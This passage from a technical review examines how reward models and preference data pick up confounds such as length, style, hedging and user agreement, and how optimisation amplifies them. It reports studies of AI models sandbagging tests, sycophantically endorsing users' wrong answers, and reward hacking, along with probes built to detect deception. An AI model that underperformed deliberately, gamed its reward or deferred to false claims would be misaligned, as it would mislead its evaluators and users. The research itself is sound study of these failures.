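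The nine answers in the table show the same reversal. Quality falls with length within each model, but rises by 1.2 points per 100 words across all nine answers. The team can find the reversal by comparing answers within a model, but only if it has the quality of each answer. Inherited scores can't be used for this because they are the same for every answer from a given model.

### A lie detector that recognised the author

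Inherited labels also occur in research on deception. A model *sandbags* when it deliberately underperforms on a test. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained probes to detect sandbagging from embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a text. The probes caught 89% of the deceptive texts (95% confidence interval 82 to 94) in an evaluation that mixed several models' texts, but only 2% (0 to 8) when the honest and deceptive texts came from the same model.

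The share caught depends on the threshold, so the 2% alone does not rule out a weak signal of deception in the probes' scores. The probes also separated honest text by one model from honest text by another with high accuracy, which is more direct evidence of what they had learned. Lin and colleagues conclude that the probes detected which model had written the text.

If one model writes all the deceptive examples and another writes all the honest ones, the data cannot separate deception from any other consistent difference between the two models' writing. Reward models can likewise learn to give higher scores to particular models' styles. A random split into training and test texts does not expose the problem, because both sets contain texts from the same models. Holding out all the texts from some models can expose it.

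### Averaging over raters

Unlike a rating shared by all of a model's answers, votes on individual answers can differ between two answers from one model. But most reward models receive no information about who voted. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the votes but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater followed. They worked out how the Bradley-Terry loss combines votes from all these contexts into a single reward.

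Their theorem is that the fitted reward ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of the vote against all N options:

BC(a) = (1/N) · Σ_b P(a preferred to b)

An option's comparison with itself counts as ½. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward that can give each answer any score. Leaving aside a small penalty on large scores, the reason is short. At the minimum of the loss, the upward and downward pulls on each answer's score cancel, so that

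Σ_b P(a preferred to b) = Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b))

The left side is N times the Borda count of a. The right side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward.

This invented case has three answers and two types of rater. The first two rows give the value each type places on each answer.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of raters | 10 | 1 | 0 |
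| 40% of raters | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average value | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.30 |

A has by far the highest average value and wins 60% of the vote against either rival. But B beats C unanimously, which lifts B's Borda count above A's. The fitted rewards are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C, so the reward model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, when the actual figure is 40%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failure of Borda, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other option head-to-head.

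If the team drops C from the dataset, A wins, so the reward's ranking of two answers depends on which other answers the team collected. The majority could also make A win by pretending to prefer C to B, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters may have an incentive to misreport their preferences this way.

The Borda count also discards how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it equals the average of each rater's percentile ranking of an answer, so a rater for whom an answer is vital counts about as much as one who mildly prefers it. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from customers who mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of customers lose 1 point from reading about it and 20% gain 10, the average customer gains 1.2 points. But the majority votes against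 mentioning the grant, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

No algorithm can always recover average value from comparisons, because multiplying one rater's values by ten can change the average without changing any of that rater's votes. Least-squares regression on numerical ratings converges to the average if raters report their values on a common scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues caution that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too. They also find that the reward generally ranks answers by their average value when hidden context adds noise that is independent between answers and has the same distribution for each.

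To detect the harmful cases, they trained reward models that output a distribution of scores for each answer. They then computed r², the share of the variation in scores that the text explains. On HH-RLHF, one version of the model gave 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined, where the rater's objective was hidden. Another version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. A single value of r² is hard to interpret because the two versions differ so much on the same data, but both gave a lower r² on the combined data. The method also does not identify the hidden context.

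A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher for 25.1% of a set of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Ranking responses by a pessimistic estimate, the bottom 1% of each response's distribution, reduced this to 20.3% with one version and 13.4% with the other. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to about 66%.

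### When the options depend on the rater

The Borda result assumes that everyone in the population could have seen the same comparisons. If people with different tastes see different options, as the medical experts in the previous section did, the observed shares no longer describe that population. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson call this *choice-set confounding* in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021).

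In their example, a quarter of the population are cat people, who choose a dog 25% of the time, and the rest are dog people, who choose a dog 75% of the time. Adding a fish to the options doesn't change anyone's chance of choosing a dog. Three quarters of the cat people are offered only a cat and a dog, and the others are offered a fish as well. The proportions are reversed for dog people. Out of 16 people, the counts are as follows.

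| Options | Cat people | Dog people | Share choosing the dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| Cat, dog, fish | 1 | 9 | 70% |

A fish seems to make dogs more attractive. In the whole population, 62.5% would choose the dog from either set.

Tomlinson and colleagues adapt two corrections from causal inference. *Inverse probability weighting* weights each choice by the inverse of the probability that a person of that type would see those options. In the first row, that probability was ¾ for the three cat people, who therefore count as four, and ¼ for the three dog people, who count as twelve. The dog's share becomes (4 × 0.25 + 12 × 0.75)/16 = 62.5%, and the second row gives the same answer. *Regression* adds the chooser's characteristics to the model of preferences, which here means estimating the dog's share separately for cat people (25%) and dog people (75%).

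Besides positivity, weighting requires data on everything that links a person's tastes to the options they see. This is plausible if an algorithm chose the options and the analyst has the algorithm's inputs. It is much less plausible if people found the options by browsing or, by the same reasoning, if they wrote the prompts themselves. Regression requires a correctly specified model and characteristics that fully account for people's preferences. These requirements are usually harder to meet, but regression gives estimates for individuals as well as for the population. Analysts can combine the two methods, but the estimates are noisier.

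Tomlinson and colleagues found signs of the problem in two San Francisco travel surveys that researchers often use to study how the available options affect choices. Driving was an option only for respondents with a licence and a car in the household, so the available options depended on the respondent. The effects of these options were highly significant at first (p < 10⁻¹⁰), but not after the team controlled for respondents' characteristics (p = 0.08 and 0.36). In hotel bookings from Expedia, weighting sharply reduced the apparent dislike of high prices. That dislike probably appeared stronger without weighting because Expedia already shows people hotels that suit them, so they pick the cheapest. The data contain no choices from randomly selected hotels, so nobody can check the corrected estimate directly.

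### Community Notes

Both corrections need information about the raters. Community Notes, the fact-checking programme of the social network X, tries to infer the relevant differences from the votes themselves. Contributors write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other contributors rate the notes Helpful (1), Somewhat Helpful (0.5) or Not Helpful (0). Until February 2022 X used a majority rule, under which, according to Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, a note needed Helpful votes from 84% of its raters. Partisans tended to approve of notes from their own side, so X switched to a model that predicts the rating of note n by rater u:

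r(u,n) = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

The constant μ is the general level of ratings. The rater intercept i_u measures how generous the rater is, so approval from someone who approves of everything adds little to a note's score. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on an axis, and their product raises the prediction when both are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept i_n is the approval that the other terms don't explain. X treats i_n as the note's helpfulness and requires it to be at least 0.40, and the note must also pass some further checks.

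The model receives no political information. It learns the axis that best predicts the votes, and Li and Bakker (2026) report in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that this axis aligns closely with political ideology in practice. Identifying which end is left and which is right requires outside information, because reversing the sign of every factor leaves the predictions unchanged (*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, 2026).

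To see how the model separates helpfulness from agreement, put two camps of raters at f_u = +1 and f_u = −1, with μ = 0.5 and every i_u = 0. Everyone in the first camp rates note P Helpful and everyone in the second rates it Not Helpful, but 90% of its raters belong to the first camp. Note Q gets Helpful votes from 90% of each camp and Not Helpful votes from the rest. Both notes have 90% approval and would pass a majority rule. Ignoring the penalties on large values, the model solves two equations for each note:

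- P: 0.5 + i_n + f_n = 1 and 0.5 + i_n − f_n = 0, so i_n = 0 and f_n = 0.5.
- Q: 0.5 + i_n + f_n = 0.9 and 0.5 + i_n − f_n = 0.9, so i_n = 0.4 and f_n = 0.

Only Q reaches the threshold, and the larger turnout from P's supporters makes no difference.

This requires ratings from both camps. If only the first camp had rated P, the one remaining equation would be i_n + f_n = 0.5, which isn't enough to separate helpfulness from agreement. The penalties would then determine the split. X's published code penalises squared intercepts five times as heavily as squared factors, so P would get an i_n of 0.08 and an f_n of 0.42. This treats one-sided approval as mostly partisan, which is a cautious default.

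Even ratings from both camps don't fix where zero lies on each axis, an ambiguity that *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (2026) describes as a possible shift along the axis. If we subtract 1 from every rater's position, so that the camps are at 0 and −2, and add each note's f_n to its intercept, all predicted ratings stay the same, but P's intercept becomes 0.5 and P passes. In practice the penalties set the zero point by favouring small numbers, so a note's helpfulness depends partly on which raters are in the pool.

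The penalties also pull i_n towards zero when a note has few ratings. Li and Bakker saw this when they compared notes written by a language model with human notes on the same posts. The model's notes usually arrived later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. The average helpfulness scores were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.24. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the model's notes scored 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a statistically significant difference.

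The model cannot correct for a preference that both camps share. If everyone likes a confident tone, tone raises i_n just as accuracy does. Independent judgements of the notes are therefore valuable, but few exist. Bertani and colleagues had ten evaluators assess 80 notes from before the algorithm change and 80 from after. The later notes scored higher on average, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.155).

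### One axis or two

X deliberately kept the factor one-dimensional because the programme began with few contributors and more dimensions risked overfitting (*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, 2026). In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) tested whether one dimension is still enough by fitting the model with different numbers of factors to 55.7 million ratings and measuring its error on held-out ratings.

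| Factors | Error on held-out ratings | Reduction from the last factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.377 | |
| 1 | 0.309 | 0.069 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.019 |
| 3 | 0.289 | 0.001 |

The second factor clearly improves prediction, but the third barely does. Held-out error is the right test, rather than share of variance, because when Andreou and Sirivianos shuffled the ratings at random, a second factor still accounted for half of the variance among the note factors without improving prediction.

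The second factor also helps predict ratings on new topics. Andreou and Sirivianos estimated raters' positions without any notes on COVID or Ukraine, then used those positions to predict ratings of such notes. Adding the second factor reduced the error from 0.335 to 0.271 for COVID and from 0.352 to 0.282 for Ukraine. A rater's position therefore reflects more than the subject of the notes. They interpret the second axis as trust in institutions, because COVID and Ukraine notes lie furthest out on it, but they have no direct measure of trust. The axis in the transfer test also correlated only weakly with the proposed trust axis (0.26). Region, language and raters' general leniency may account for part of it.

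In a larger fit to 212.9 million ratings, among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided the political camps, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second axis, but only 11.7% of those that divided raters most on that axis. Adding a second factor to the model without changing the publication rule would not get the divisive notes published, because their intercepts are low with either one factor or two. Some of them may be less helpful.

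The one-factor model doesn't capture that people at one end of the second axis find these notes helpful. It records the notes as having little political slant and modest appeal. X could use a second factor to require agreement across both divides, which would be stricter than the present rule, or across either one, which would be more permissive. Andreou and Sirivianos leave that choice open.

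## What reward models learn besides quality

Concern about confounds in reward models began with response length. By 2023 several teams had noticed that RLHF made chatbots wordier, but they mostly blamed the optimiser. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, traced the effect to the reward models. They used three datasets: WebGPT, in which people compared answers to general questions; Stack, which takes its labels from upvotes on technical forums; and RLCD, in which a language model was instructed to write both the better and the worse answers.

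| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won (%) | 55.7 | 59.6 | 63.1 |
| Reward model's accuracy (%) | 61.5 | 70.0 | 80.0 |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy after balancing (%) | 52.6 | 61.9 | 73.1 |
| Correlation after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

The longer answer won only a modest majority of the comparisons, but among eight answers to the same prompt, reward rose steeply with length. Singhal and colleagues then balanced the training data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every difference in length. On WebGPT, the new reward model did barely better than chance, so the old one had apparently learned little besides length. On Stack, the new model still reached 61.9% accuracy, with almost no correlation between reward and length. On RLCD, balancing hardly changed that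 correlation. The team's explanation is that reward models make low-confidence predictions on most pairs and high-confidence predictions on a few easy ones, which tend to be pairs where the longer answer won.

*A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF* measured how much of the reward gained in training came from length. It sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each bin before and after training. On WebGPT the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bins, so about 98% of the gain came from moving to longer answers. This estimate is rough because few bins held many answers from both before and after training. Length's share of the gain was 73% on RLCD and 47% on Stack.

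Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a rule that rewards the policy for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, this policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for a policy trained on the learned reward. Language models judged the comparisons in place of humans, and they may favour length too. But the policy trained on length wrote only 118 tokens on average, while picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens and a win rate of just 48%. Training for length evidently changed something else as well, and Singhal and colleagues suspect that it made the answers more descriptive.

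### Rewriting one feature at a time

Longer answers usually differ from shorter ones in other ways too, so a correlation with length may reflect those other differences. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore built pairs of answers meant to differ in only one feature. They studied five features: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones).

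A language model rewrites an answer to increase the feature, then rewrites the result to remove it. The method compares the two rewrites with each other, not with the original. Any rewriting leaves traces, such as a smoother style, which both rewrites share. Comparing a rewrite with the original would mix those traces with the feature.

The team made 100 pairs per feature and collected three human judgements on each. They tested four reward models and three commercial models acting as judges. The reward models have 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data. They report two rates. *Skew* is how often a model scores the altered answer higher. *Miscalibration* is how often its choice differs from the human majority's.

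The models chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half for jargon and vagueness, which is about what random choice would produce. For structure the figure was only about 15%, because people also preferred the structured versions. Structure is therefore hardly a confound if the aim is to predict what these raters like. On sycophancy, the reward models chose the agreeable answer about as often as people did, but often in different pairs. The commercial judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

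Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source in 2,500 pairs from the training data. When only one of the two answers was structured, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the presence of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. They conclude that reward models can amplify slight imbalances in the data into strong preferences.

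The miscalibration rate is weak evidence for this conclusion. Suppose each rater prefers jargon with probability 54.4%, and a reward model learns exactly that. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it scores the answer with jargon 0.18 higher. It will therefore favor the jargon in every pair that differs in nothing else, while a majority of three raters will choose it only 57% of the time. The miscalibration rate is then 43%, even though the reward model has learned the raters' preference perfectly. The opposite signs of the two average correlations are stronger evidence, because they mean that people slightly disfavored these features while the reward model favored them.

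The training data also do little to explain why reward models like vague answers so much more than people do. The correlation between vagueness and human choices was about the same in the training sample as on the rewritten pairs. The rewriting is imperfect too. The published example for length expands a sentence on the benefits of exercise by mentioning jogging, cycling, a daily target of 30 minutes and a stress hormone, which adds some information as well as length.

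### Tests with a known right answer

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, mostly against the correct answers to factual or mathematical questions rather than the judgments of human majorities. Three were from the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one was from the Allen Institute for AI, and one was an older model built on DeBERTa, a smaller type of language model.

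To test for length bias, researchers had a language model attempt a set of school maths problems 100 times each, and kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, averaging 171 and 184 words. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model that scores only correctness should prefer the correct solution equally often whether it is short or long, but none of the five tested did. The DeBERTa model couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones at their original lengths, but it often preferred the correct solution once it was expanded. Several of the newer models instead penalized correct solutions for being wordy, sometimes scoring them below a concise incorrect one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

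The sign of the length effect depends on how it is measured. Fein and colleagues describe Skywork-Llama-8B as overcorrected, but its reward still correlated with length (0.27) across the varied answers of a standard benchmark. Both can be true if longer answers on the benchmark also tend to be better, so that the reward rises with length even though wordiness alone lowers it.

Hedging had a more uniform effect. The team put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to questions from four benchmarks. When they hedged the correct answer, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five reward models also scored a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one, the opposite of what a designer who values honesty about uncertainty would want. The position of an answer in a list of options also had an effect, of between 2% and 28% depending on the model.

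To test whether the reward model favors agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues kept only questions that the model already got right, then added the user's answer to the prompt.

| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong (%) | Agrees when the user is right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8 | 89.3 |
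| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3 | 99.6 |

The AllenAI model comes closest to simple deference. DeBERTa, by contrast, agreed with the right answer only 60% of the time, even though it had picked that answer without any prompting, so the user's remark seems to have disrupted its scoring generally. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models did not favor sycophancy more than people did, but the two teams used the word for different things. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured praise for a user's opinion, which is a matter of tone, while the results here concern endorsing a wrong answer, which is a factual error.

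User agreement is also hard to remove. When Fein and colleagues tried to remove it from the reward models' activations, agreement with users' right answers fell along with agreement with their wrong ones, or something else got worse. A user's answer is often evidence about the truth, so a reward model that ignored it would lose useful information.

### The style of particular models

A reward model may also favour text that sounds like a certain language model. This is difficult to test by rewriting, because nobody can list what makes up a model's style. Fein and colleagues used likelihood instead. For a language model m, they computed the average log-probability per byte that m assigns to a response, which is high for text m might have written. Since plain, predictable text gets a high value from every model, they subtracted the median value from nine other models:

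Δs_m(x,y) = s_m(y|x) − median of s_p(y|x) over the other models p

They then computed the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, between Δs_m and the reward for each of ten choices of m. They used 4,800 responses from 24 language models to 2,400 prompts.

Averaged over the ten language models, the size of the correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12 for every reward model. For some individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. The paper's statement that individual styles are associated with 4% to 16% of the variance in reward ranks comes from squaring 0.2 and 0.4. The average correlation corresponds to about 1% of the variance.

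If reward and typicality of m were both normally distributed, a correlation of 0.2 between them would mean that the more typical of two random responses gets the higher reward 57% of the time. A correlation of 0.4 would raise that to 64%. An effect of that size could matter when a developer uses the reward to choose between models or to train one. The correlations stayed significant when the team changed the averaging, the units and the set of comparison models, so they are probably not an artifact of the formula.

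However, the squared correlation can't show that style causes the reward. If m writes well, text resembling m's will deserve higher scores, and even a perfect judge's scores would show the same correlation. The figure also pools responses to different prompts. Preference data don't determine a reward model's general level on each prompt, so part of the association may come from differences between prompts that would have no effect on the best policy. The percentages for several language models also can't be added together, because the models' styles overlap. To learn how much the reward depends on style, someone would have to change the style of a response while keeping its content.

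### Padding or information

Length is the hardest case for the definition of a confound because extra words may be padding or may add something that raters are right to value. *A Long Way to Go* gives evidence for suppressing it. Raters preferred longer answers only slightly, while the reward models relied heavily on length. A policy can also add words far more easily than knowledge. Suppression worked on Stack, where the policy trained on the balanced reward wrote 148 tokens on average, compared with 257 for the standard one, and won 57% of the comparisons between them. If the simulated judges favoured length, their bias would have hurt the shorter answers.

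Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length matters mainly because longer answers contain more information. With GPT-4 as the main judge, they compared variants of GPT-4's own answers. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones, but answers repeated three times or padded with unrelated details lost to the originals. A reward model may behave differently from GPT-4. Hu and colleagues also measure information by how unpredictable a text is, which is not the same as how useful it is.

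If length often carries information, suppressing it everywhere should make a reward model less accurate. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* on WebGPT with Vicuna-7B, an open language model. They compared standard training with two ways of suppressing length: balancing the data, and ODIN, which trains separate scores for quality and length and then discards the length score. They also proposed ALBM (adaptive length bias mitigation).

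| Training | Accuracy (%) | Errors when raters chose the longer answer (%) | Errors when raters chose the shorter answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2 | 19.5 | 64.2 |
| Balanced | 59.1 | 44.3 | 37.2 |
| ODIN | 57.9 | 45.1 | 39.1 |
| ALBM | 63.2 | 30.5 | 46.6 |

Suppression lowered accuracy by three to four points, and errors more than doubled where raters had chosen the longer answer. Bu and colleagues call those cases length-sensitive queries and say that such questions need detailed answers, but they sorted the data only by which answer won. Any reward model that relies less on length will make more errors where the longer answer won and fewer where the shorter one did, even if no question needs more detail than another. The two columns on the right therefore mostly show how much each reward model relies on length.

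The loss of overall accuracy doesn't have this problem, but accuracy is measured against the raters' votes, which can be biased. Suppose raters judge on content in 90% of pairs, and in the other 10% they choose the worse response because it is padded. A reward model that judged content perfectly would score 90%, and one that had also learned the raters' bias would score 100%. So accuracy would drop if suppression removed useful information, but also if it removed a bias the model shares with the raters.

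ALBM lets the weight on length vary with the prompt:

r(x,y) = q(x,y) + a(x)·ℓ(x,y)

Here q is a quality score trained towards zero correlation with length, ℓ is a score trained towards high correlation with length, and a(x) is a weight computed from the prompt alone. Some questions seem to need longer answers. In a separate dataset of forum posts, the correlation between human ratings and length varied by topic, and ALBM's dependence on length followed that pattern more closely than the alternatives did. This is better evidence than the table because a question's topic is fixed before anyone votes, though the dataset covers only four forums.

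The gain in accuracy is less certain. ALBM beat standard training on one further dataset (65.1% vs. 63.4%) but did worse on Stack (59.1% vs. 60.7%) and with two other base models. It consistently beat the two methods that suppress length uniformly. The form of the correction is also unsettled. Zhao, Cai and colleagues object in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* that earlier methods either assume a linear relation between length and reward or don't specify one. And because a(x) is learned from the same votes as everything else, it can capture on which prompts raters choose longer answers, but not on which prompts the longer answer is better.

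### What the votes leave open

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give a formal definition of a spurious feature. Let R be the true reward and let φ₁, …, φ_K be measured features of a response. Feature φ_i is *spurious* on a given distribution of texts if

E[R | x, all the other features]

does not depend on φ_i. In words, once the prompt and the other features are known, learning φ_i tells you nothing more about how good the response is.

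Whether length is spurious then depends on which other features are on the list. If the list includes the number of relevant facts, and length has no further value, length is spurious. If the list omits the number of facts, length is a clue to it and so is not spurious, even though the texts and their true rewards are the same. Lamparth and colleagues accept this consequence. They treat length as a mediator of several mechanisms, and their definition may keep it among the relevant features whenever it correlates with the true reward.

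The definition also refers to R, which nobody observes. Suppose the longer answer in every pair also has more facts and wins 70% of the votes. We can't tell from these data whether voters prefer length or facts, a problem called aliasing, because the data lack the comparisons in the last two rows below.

| Comparison | Raters value facts | Raters value length |
|---|---|---|
| Long answer with more facts against a short one | 70% | 70% |
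| Padded answer against a short one with the same facts | 50% | 70% |
| More facts against fewer, at equal length | 70% | 50% |

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (2025) proposes generating comparisons like those in the last two rows, where the responses differ in length but have similar content, or differ in content but have similar length. A reward model trained on these comparisons showed less length bias, and the policy trained with it gave more concise answers.

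Even a complete set of such comparisons would show only what influences the raters. If padded answers won 60% of the votes against short ones with the same facts, the raters might be mistaking length for effort, or they might find a slower explanation easier to follow. Both accounts predict the same votes, so collecting more of them wouldn't show which is right. A team that generates padded answers and marks them as losers, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did when they retrained their reward models, is deciding for itself that raters are wrong to prefer them.

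In mathematics, whether an answer is right doesn't depend on human preferences. Fein and colleagues asked that wordiness alone never lead a reward model to prefer a wrong solution to a right one, though the reward could still depend on length. They could check this without deciding how long a good solution should be. They acknowledge that the trade-off is harder to measure for open-ended questions, where developers most need a learned reward.

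## What optimisation does to a confounded reward

The raters in Bharadwaj and colleagues' sample preferred jargon only slightly, which amounts to a bonus of 0.18 in a Bradley-Terry reward. A bonus this small rarely changes the outcome of a comparison when one answer is clearly better. It can matter far more once a policy is trained against the reward, because the best policy depends exponentially on the reward.

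### From a slight bonus to a common habit

For a single prompt with reward R(y), the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives with a Lagrange multiplier, is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

Now let R(y) = q(y) + w·c(y), where q is quality, c is 1 if the response has the confound and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the bonus. Take two responses of equal quality, y₁ with the confound and y₀ without it. The quality terms cancel:

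π*(y₁)/π*(y₀) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₀) · exp(w/β)

If quality has the same distribution with and without the confound, training also multiplies the overall odds of the confound by exp(w/β). A bonus of w = 0.2 corresponds to raters preferring the confound 55% of the time. At β = 0.05, the factor is exp(4), or about 54.6. If the confound appears in 2% of the reference model's responses, training raises its odds from 0.0204 to 1.11, and its share of responses to 53%.

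| β | Factor on the odds | Share of responses with the feature (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 2.4 |
| 0.2 | 2.72 | 5.3 |
| 0.1 | 7.39 | 13 |
| 0.05 | 54.6 | 53 |
| 0.02 | 22,026 | 99.8 |

Only the ratio w/β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

The KL penalty doesn't prevent this. At β = 0.05, going from 2% to 53% adds 0.07 to the policy's penalty and 0.10 to its reward. A larger β would suppress the feature, but it would suppress real improvements equally, since a gain of 0.2 in quality gets the same factor of 54.6. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that KL penalties, reward clipping and early stopping limit how much reward a policy can gain but cannot distinguish real improvement from reward hacking. Developers also have a reason to keep β small. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), weakening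 the penalty generally improved the benchmark results of two 7-billion-parameter models, up to a point.

Picking the best of N responses, as the Meta team did with N = 4, has a more limited effect in a single round. If 2% of candidates have the feature, at least one of four has it 1 − 0.98⁴ = 7.8% of the time, so at most 7.8% of winners can have it. But the share can grow if the policy learns to reproduce the winners and the team repeats the process. If responses with the feature always beat those without it, the share reaches 28% after two rounds and 73% after three.

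When quality and the confound are related, optimisation multiplies the odds of the feature by the mean of exp(R/β) over reference responses with the feature, divided by the mean over those without it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* and apply it to agreement with a user's false belief. They point out that a few very high rewards can dominate an average of exponentials. Suppose every answer that corrects the user scores 0, while 90% of agreeing answers score −0.2 and the other 10% score 0.5. Agreeing answers average −0.13, and at β = 1 the odds of agreement fall by a tenth. At β = 0.1 they rise fifteenfold, although a developer who compared only the average rewards would expect training to reduce agreement.

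Shapira and colleagues then checked how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to the model's answer, and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those prompts as N grew, and less common on the rest. Optimisation is therefore not inherently biased towards sycophancy, and it can help where the reward favours the truth. The team instructed the model to produce clear examples of each kind of response, so the 30–40% may not carry over to what a chatbot would write without those instructions.

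The confound can also be something the reference model already does most of the time. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators tend to favour text that is likely under a base model, even among equally correct responses. Suppose the reward includes a term α·log π_ref(y) for this taste. The best policy is then proportional to π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(q(y)/β). If α equals β, training squares the reference probabilities, so two equally good answers go from 80% and 20% to 94% and 6%. Collecting more preferences would not help, because the reward describes the annotators' taste correctly.

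### Accurate rewards that ruined a policy

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) gave an early demonstration, in simulated robots, of how badly optimising a confounded reward can go wrong. It covers three tasks: in Reacher, a robot arm must move its tip to a target; in Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth; and in Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task has a known true reward, which the team used to label 52,326 comparisons between recorded attempts. They fitted a small neural network to the labels with the Bradley-Terry loss, then trained a policy on the learned reward.

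| Task | Accuracy of the learned reward on test pairs (%) | Success after training on the learned reward (%) | Success after training on the true reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
| Feeding | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 |

The optimiser did not cause the failures. In every task, the failing policy received a higher learned reward than the successful one (45.0 versus 3.4 in Reacher).

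The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun. Fast rotation was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the network gave it a small positive weight. That small weight had a large effect because the trained policy rotated far faster than any recorded attempt. In the earlier calculation, optimisation instead made a fixed feature more frequent. Both can happen with response length, since a policy can produce long responses more often and can also make them longer than usual.

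In Feeding, the network learned the signed distance from spoon to mouth instead of the absolute distance. Most attempts approached from in front of the face, where the two nearly coincide, so the data could barely separate them. The policy trained on this reward moved the spoon towards the head and then behind it. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved Reacher but not Feeding, because in Feeding the network misused a relevant input, the position of the spoon, which the reward needs.

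Test accuracy was a poor guide even for choosing between rewards. Tien and colleagues found that some rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5%. Adding noise to the labels could leave test accuracy as high as before while the policy's performance collapsed. They also tried penalising the policy for leaving the training distribution, using a second network to estimate how far it had moved. Performance got worse because the policy exploited that network's errors too.

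These reward models were tiny by the standards of language models, and the main experiments lacked the constraint that RLHF uses to keep the policy close to a competent starting point. The failures are therefore probably more extreme than a chatbot's would be. But the labels came from the true reward, so they were cleaner than any human votes. The confounds arose entirely from which attempts the data contained.

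### Reward hacking through correlated proxies

*Reward hacking* usually means that a policy does well on the reward it trains on but badly by the designer's standards. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) turns this into a definition with two conditions, which compares a policy π with a base policy π_base, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Here R is the true reward, R̃ is the proxy, and J(π, R) is π's average true reward.

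- Over the behaviour of the base policy, R̃ has a positive correlation r with R.
- After optimisation for R̃, the policy has a lower true reward than the base policy: J(π, R) < J(π_base, R).

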